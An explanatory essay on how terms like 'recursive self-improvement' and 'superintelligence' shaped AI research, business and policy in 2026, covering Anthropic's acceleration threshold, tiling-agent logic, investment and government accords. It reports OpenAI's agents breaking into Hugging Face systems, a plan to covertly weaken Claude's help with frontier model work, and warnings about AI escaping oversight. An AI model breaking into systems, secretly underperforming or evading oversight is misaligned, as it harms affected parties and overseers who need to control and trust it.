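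By August, Anthropic was reporting on acceleration, but its public and private accounts differed. In public, it described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is less than 2, but METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more.

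In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it "plausible" that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR treats the threshold as an early warning, so a company can cross it while its models are still fairly safe.

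Cotra was writing about October, after three more months of progress. She reduces the policy's speed test to two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must plausibly explain that progress. On 6 November, she concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. Her case is strong on the second condition, but on the first it relies on treating 1.9 as about 2 and on METR's baseline being close enough to the policy's.

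The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in the finding.

### A threshold met by expectation

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR in a statement on 5 November (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised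 a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

Anthropic answered the question about the threshold before that report, in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The 26 October version warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November Anthropic added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

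The phrase "observe or expect" in the policy allows this, with good reason, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced the model. If the pace doubles in January but the scores don't reflect it until September, a company that waits for the scores works at the new speed under its old safeguards for eight months.

A forecast is also much harder to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things. Anthropic used its forecast to declare the threshold met, apparently against its own interest, when it could have pointed to the 1.9 figure and waited. Another company could use the same wording to forecast a slowdown and not declare the threshold met.

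Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for "eyes on everything", meaning that the company records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and better internal testing for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the 10 November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

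## Has the vocabulary shaped research, business and policy?

Anthropic's policy commits it to certain safeguards once research moves fast enough, so the wording of a safety threshold has effects. It is harder to tell whether the wider vocabulary of self-improving AI has changed anything. Far more people used it in 2026 than before, but a word can spread without changing what people do. Showing an effect on behaviour requires comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the word. Beliefs are easier to test, because an experimenter can give two groups the same description under different names and compare their answers.

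### Proofs for a machine that rewrites itself

The best evidence of an effect on behaviour comes from a small research programme in mathematical logic. In 2013 the MIRI post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft by Yudkowsky and a colleague, Herreshoff. A "tiling" agent approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

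The problem comes directly from the idea of a seed AI, which might rewrite itself an enormous number of times. Even a tiny chance of corrupting its goals in each rewrite would add up, as in Clark's calculation about alignment techniques. A proof that each rewrite is safe would remove that risk, as long as the proof's assumptions were true.

Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. If it builds a successor that follows the same rule, it can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor is meant to find actions that the machine would not. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, rules out such a guarantee. If T is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements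 P that it can already prove.

To prove this, let L be the sentence "If T can prove L, then P is true". Gödel showed how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way.

1. Suppose T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. If T could prove L, it could also prove that it had done so. Putting those two facts together would give it a proof of P.
3. So if T can prove L, it can prove P, and by step 1, P is true.
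4. But "if T can prove L, then P is true" is L itself, so T has just proved L.
5. P then follows from step 3, so T has proved P.

A system that vouched for all of its own proofs would end up proving any statement, whether "this rewrite is safe" or "0 = 1". *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that this is a basic difficulty for a machine about to rewrite itself, because the machine cannot even confirm that its current reasoning is sound.

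One workaround is for each machine to use a stronger system than its successor. Let T+1 be T with an extra axiom that everything T proves is true. A machine that uses T+1 can trust a successor that uses T, but every successor then has to use a weaker system than its maker. A machine that starts with T+5 reaches T after five rewrites and cannot then approve another successor that uses even T. An intelligence explosion would need successors at least as capable as their makers.

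The 2013 draft contained two constructions that avoid the decline. In both, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, and no agent's power to prove things falls below a level set at the start. A reader commenting on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested a simpler approach, requiring every successor to keep the same safety rule in the same system T. The reader then asked whether it was too great a drawback that the machines could never improve their basic logic. In Yudkowsky's terms, this requirement would bring back a protected level, which a seed AI was meant to do without.

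Researchers probably would not have taken up this problem in 2013 without picturing an AI that edits its own code, but the idea probably mattered more than the name "seed AI". Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 also rewrote itself based on proofs, but he described it in different terms. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites both lines of work, alongside recent systems that use language models to do research.

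### After AI came to mean trained networks

MIRI thought the easiest and fastest route to powerful AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower algorithms rather than proofs, according to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). It expected a design that put safety first to look very different, and was working on that kind of design because it thought people should build it. Its forecast about machine learning was largely right.

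That left its research open to an obvious objection. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observed that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. It also argued that a proof about the outside world rests on assumed probabilities and so is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Proofs in pure mathematics avoid this weakness, but a machine that acts in the world needs more than pure mathematics.

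A graduate student commenting on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* had already questioned the concept of self-modification, arguing that almost any learning is self-modification, so "current AI algorithms are self-modifying all the time". That definition is too broad to be much use, but it exposes an assumption in the seed AI picture that a rewrite is a deliberate event the machine can examine and approve. Training instead adjusts a network's weights repeatedly, without anyone proving that any adjustment is safe.

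Work on tiling has continued on a small scale. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents keep their properties from one generation to the next, so Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

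The vocabulary of optimization was easier to adapt to neural networks. When Hubinger and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a trained model could itself be an optimizer, they applied a concept from the older debate to the systems that companies were building. Their definition of a "mesa-optimizer" was based on internal search, which gave researchers something specific to look for, although they could have worried about models learning the wrong goals without the word. The definition may also have led them to pay less attention to networks that pursue a goal without searching.

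### How the words travelled

In 2013 Yudkowsky's own institute published the foom debate as an e-book, which introduced him as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement". Few other people were researching these subjects at the time. Sociologists have since studied how ideas from this small circle reached companies and governments.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace how effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. They describe four ways in which these ideas developed and spread: online community-building (including web forums and career advice), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to a summary of a talk by Ahmed from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP,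 members of the community now work throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, which ensures them a continuing voice in the global debate.

This is good evidence about the channels, but they carried people, money and beliefs along with words. Someone who joins an AI company after ten years of reading LessWrong brings opinions about takeoff as well as a word for it, and would probably hold the same opinions if the word were different. The channels also carried many terms that nobody adopted. Karnofsky's term PASTA came from the same community as "recursive self-improvement", and he was far better placed than most to promote it, so good connections do not explain why only one of the two caught on.

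Later writers have made larger claims. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* says the culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe drives much of today's research and policymaking, but a study of how ideas spread can't establish that. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building a separate intellectual community, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths. This separation may help explain how a term could stay in use for decades without an agreed definition, though academic fields also have loosely defined terms.

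The term "AI safety" raises a similar problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the simple view that the term covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It finds this view in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their work. If researchers use the label more narrowly than its plain meaning, someone who works on harms from today's systems can fit that meaning and still be outside the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied.

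### From forum term to company name

DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) "erupted on social media" after Anthropic's June 2026 essay. Businesses and researchers had adopted it before then. In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* presented it as the technical name for models that keep learning after their training ends. This use is unusually loose, because a model could keep learning new facts for years without getting better at learning.

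In April the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main AI conferences, was due to host the first formal workshop on RSI, and the organisers expected more than 500 people. Foom, an online magazine named after the term from the 2008 debate, asked them why their proposal and website barely mentioned safety. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that they could emphasise safety more clearly, but he thought RSI was at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods. The AI researcher David Krueger called it "unconscionable" to treat the subject like an arcane mathematics problem.

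The workshop doesn't fit well with the view that the vocabulary spreads alarm. When Yudkowsky's institute first used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", the same notice explained "Friendly AI", and the two were parts of one design. By 2026 hundreds of researchers could adopt recursive self-improvement as an engineering goal without Friendly AI.

Investors also acted before June. In May, Recursive Superintelligence, a company founded by Richard Socher and seven other researchers, announced $650 million in funding. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, a statement by one of the lead investors, puts the company's value at $4.65 billion. According to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), the company was six months old and had fewer than 30 employees, so it was valued at over $150 million per employee. Another start-up with a similar goal, Ricursive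 Intelligence, was worth about $4 billion.

GV describes the idea behind the company as "AI is code, and now AI can code". This is very close to Yudkowsky's picture from 1999, but it has a weakness that his picture did not have then. Most of a modern model's ability lies in its weights, so a system that improves its own codebase still has to train a better model. The slogan leaves out this step, which makes the self-improvement loop sound nearly complete.

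But this doesn't prove that the name attracted the money. Socher's team was well known, and investors were paying high prices for AI companies of all kinds. Nvidia and AMD, which also invested, make the chips that automated experiments run on, so they could profit even if the experiments never led to AI that improves itself.

After June many more companies used the term. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in existing systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. At the end of July OpenAI rehired the researcher Lilian Weng, partly to support work on RSI, according to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. In August the German magazine Der Spiegel (2026) wrote that few ideas were causing as much excitement among AI experts, and explained the word "foom". OpenAI published two pieces on the subject on 6 September. The programmer Simon Willison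 (2026) noticed that one of them did not spell out "RSI" and wrote, "I think it's their new AGI."

The phrase was at least 25 years old by then, so its existence cannot explain why companies took it up in 2026. The models' abilities are a better explanation, since researchers don't need a theory of takeoff to use a tool that saves them time. By Anthropic's own measurements, Claude's success rate on open-ended coding problems rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. An OpenAI chart that Willison reproduces shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

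AI's rising ability does not explain why companies chose this name, because the same work can be described without it. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TechCrunch, "They're just using AI for as much as they can."

### A product decision and a prospectus

One decision in June 2026 did depend on the idea of a self-improvement loop. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it would make the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, and that users would not be able to tell. Its stated reason was "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". It expected the change to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison thought the justification felt like science fiction. Anthropic backed down after widespread outrage from researchers.

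Anthropic also had a competitive motive, since its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued that if the laboratory with the best model really wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, it would stop using that model for frontier research and give everyone else access, so that the frontier would not advance. His proposal assumes that nobody else could use the model to build a better one, which seems unlikely, but he was right that Anthropic had restricted outsiders and not itself. The idea of recursive self-improvement made the restriction easier to justify, and competition may have made it attractive.

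Anthropic's stock market prospectus describes the loop as both a plan and a danger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets "closing the loop" as the core of the business plan, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. In the risk section, Anthropic warns that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate properly. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a broader warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

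The passages that reporters quote and Mowshowitz's summary do not show that the prospectus defines "recursive self-improvement". Mowshowitz adds the term himself, as another name for closing the loop. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* explains it as Anthropic's reliance on its own technology to produce future models, then says that AI cannot do this yet. Both statements cannot be right, because Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code. An investor who relied on this coverage would not know whether Anthropic was already engaged in recursive self-improvement or only hoped to be.

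The confusion continued after Anthropic acknowledged that its research might be moving twice as fast as before. Woodhouse made a video for The Midas Project, a group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct. In his post about it, *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, he wrote that Anthropic had "largely met its own definition" of RSI. But Anthropic's published definition requires an AI that designs its successor without people. The twofold speedup is part of Anthropic's safety threshold, which a company can meet while people still direct the research.

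### Is it marketing?

In July Sam Altman said on a podcast that the singularity had already begun. Two days later the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Business Insider that he did not think Altman believed it. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported both remarks and noted that companies promoting their technology and people warning about the speed of progress were each using "RSI" for their own purposes. In September the Chinese business site TMTPost made the same charge in *RSI概念过热，一线学者：有炒作成分*. The headline calls the concept overheated and quotes a working researcher's view that part of it is hype. The article compares warnings about AI to the boy who cried wolf and presents RSI as the latest name for the supposed danger.

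Kyunghyang Shinmun also cited TechCrunch as complaining that companies passed off even ordinary coding automation as RSI because there was no common standard. TechCrunch's May article, also called *RSI Is the New AGI*, was milder. It mentioned "a little disagreement about exactly what it means" and compared the term to AGI. The nearest thing to a complaint came from Toner, who said that using AI tools for research differed from the classic definition, in which "there are no humans needed".

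The companies' best-known responses describe how much progress they have made and do not directly address the charge of marketing. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called self-improvement "a continuum" on which everyone was making progress, but said "we aren't quite there yet" in the sense people usually mean. Anthropic said much the same in its June essay. These cautious statements do not refute the charge, because investors can still learn from them what the companies are working towards.

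Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, thinks the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any worry about AI. In his account, staff who were already anxious became more so when they saw thousands of agents working productively around them. He accepts both that "fear sells" and that the fear is real. If he is right, asking whether the companies believe their own words will not settle much, because people can sincerely believe something that also helps them raise money.

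Comparing the claim with measurements is a better check, though these also leave plenty of room for disagreement. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. A company's announcement of early signs of RSI is consistent with either estimate.

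### "Super intelligence" in government

The American government adopted a different term, "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press reported. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

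Bostrom used "superintelligence" for a threshold far above human ability. Those three commitments don't depend on where the threshold is or whether any system has crossed it, and a company could appoint the same auditor under an accord on "AI safety". The name may have helped get the attention of the president and the press, but there is no sign that it determined what the companies agreed to.

The United States and China agreed to hold talks but did not fully agree on what to call them. On 25 September Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had accepted the term. In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other name. The names could matter if officials later disagree about the agenda, because a "super intelligence" dialogue might concentrate on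 the most capable future systems, while an "AI" dialogue could just as easily cover products already on sale.

Governments also had reasons to act that had nothing to do with the vocabulary. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which would have worried officials whatever terms people used. Later that month 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement on pacing the frontier, which warned that AI might greatly accelerate its own research or escape human oversight. The statement had 1,319 signatures by the end of July. One of the signatories was Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about how to measure optimization. He is one of the people now influencing policy who learned these ideas long before AI models could do much.

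### When only the label changes

The most direct evidence that words affect beliefs about AI comes from *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022). The paper reports two online experiments, mostly with British participants, that changed only the name of the system described.

In the first study, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer program", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". They rated whatever the term brought to mind on six properties, including how complex and how controllable it was. They also judged how well it would do compared with a person at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term changed how complex and controllable they thought the system was.

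The second experiment gave 622 participants a concrete situation. In one version a system assigned maintenance work to a factory employee called Chris, and in the other it evaluated his calls with customers. The researchers used six of the terms to describe the system and added a comparison with a human manager. Participants rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it. Langer and colleagues conclude that terminology affects evaluations such as trust, and warn that people could choose terms strategically to influence opinion.

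Controllability is central to the argument about AI risk, so it matters that a label alone can change how controllable a system seems. But the groups in these experiments were small, with only about 40 to 45 people each, because the first study tested ten terms and the second fourteen combinations. Participants spent four to eight minutes on the task and knew almost nothing else about the system. The researchers expected labels to matter most under those conditions, because people with little information rely on whatever stands out. A newspaper reader who meets "recursive self-improvement" in a headline is in roughly that position, unlike an engineer at Anthropic.

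No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested "superintelligence" or "recursive self-improvement" in the same way. It would not be hard to do. Researchers could give three groups the same description of a laboratory where AI has doubled the speed of research and people still set the goals, but call this "recursive self-improvement" for the first group, "automated AI research" for the second and "faster software development" for the third. They could then ask each group how soon it expected AI to surpass people, how dangerous that would be and whether the government should step in. A fourth group could read the first group's description with the laboratory's test scores added, which would show whether the name still affected the answers when people had other evidence.
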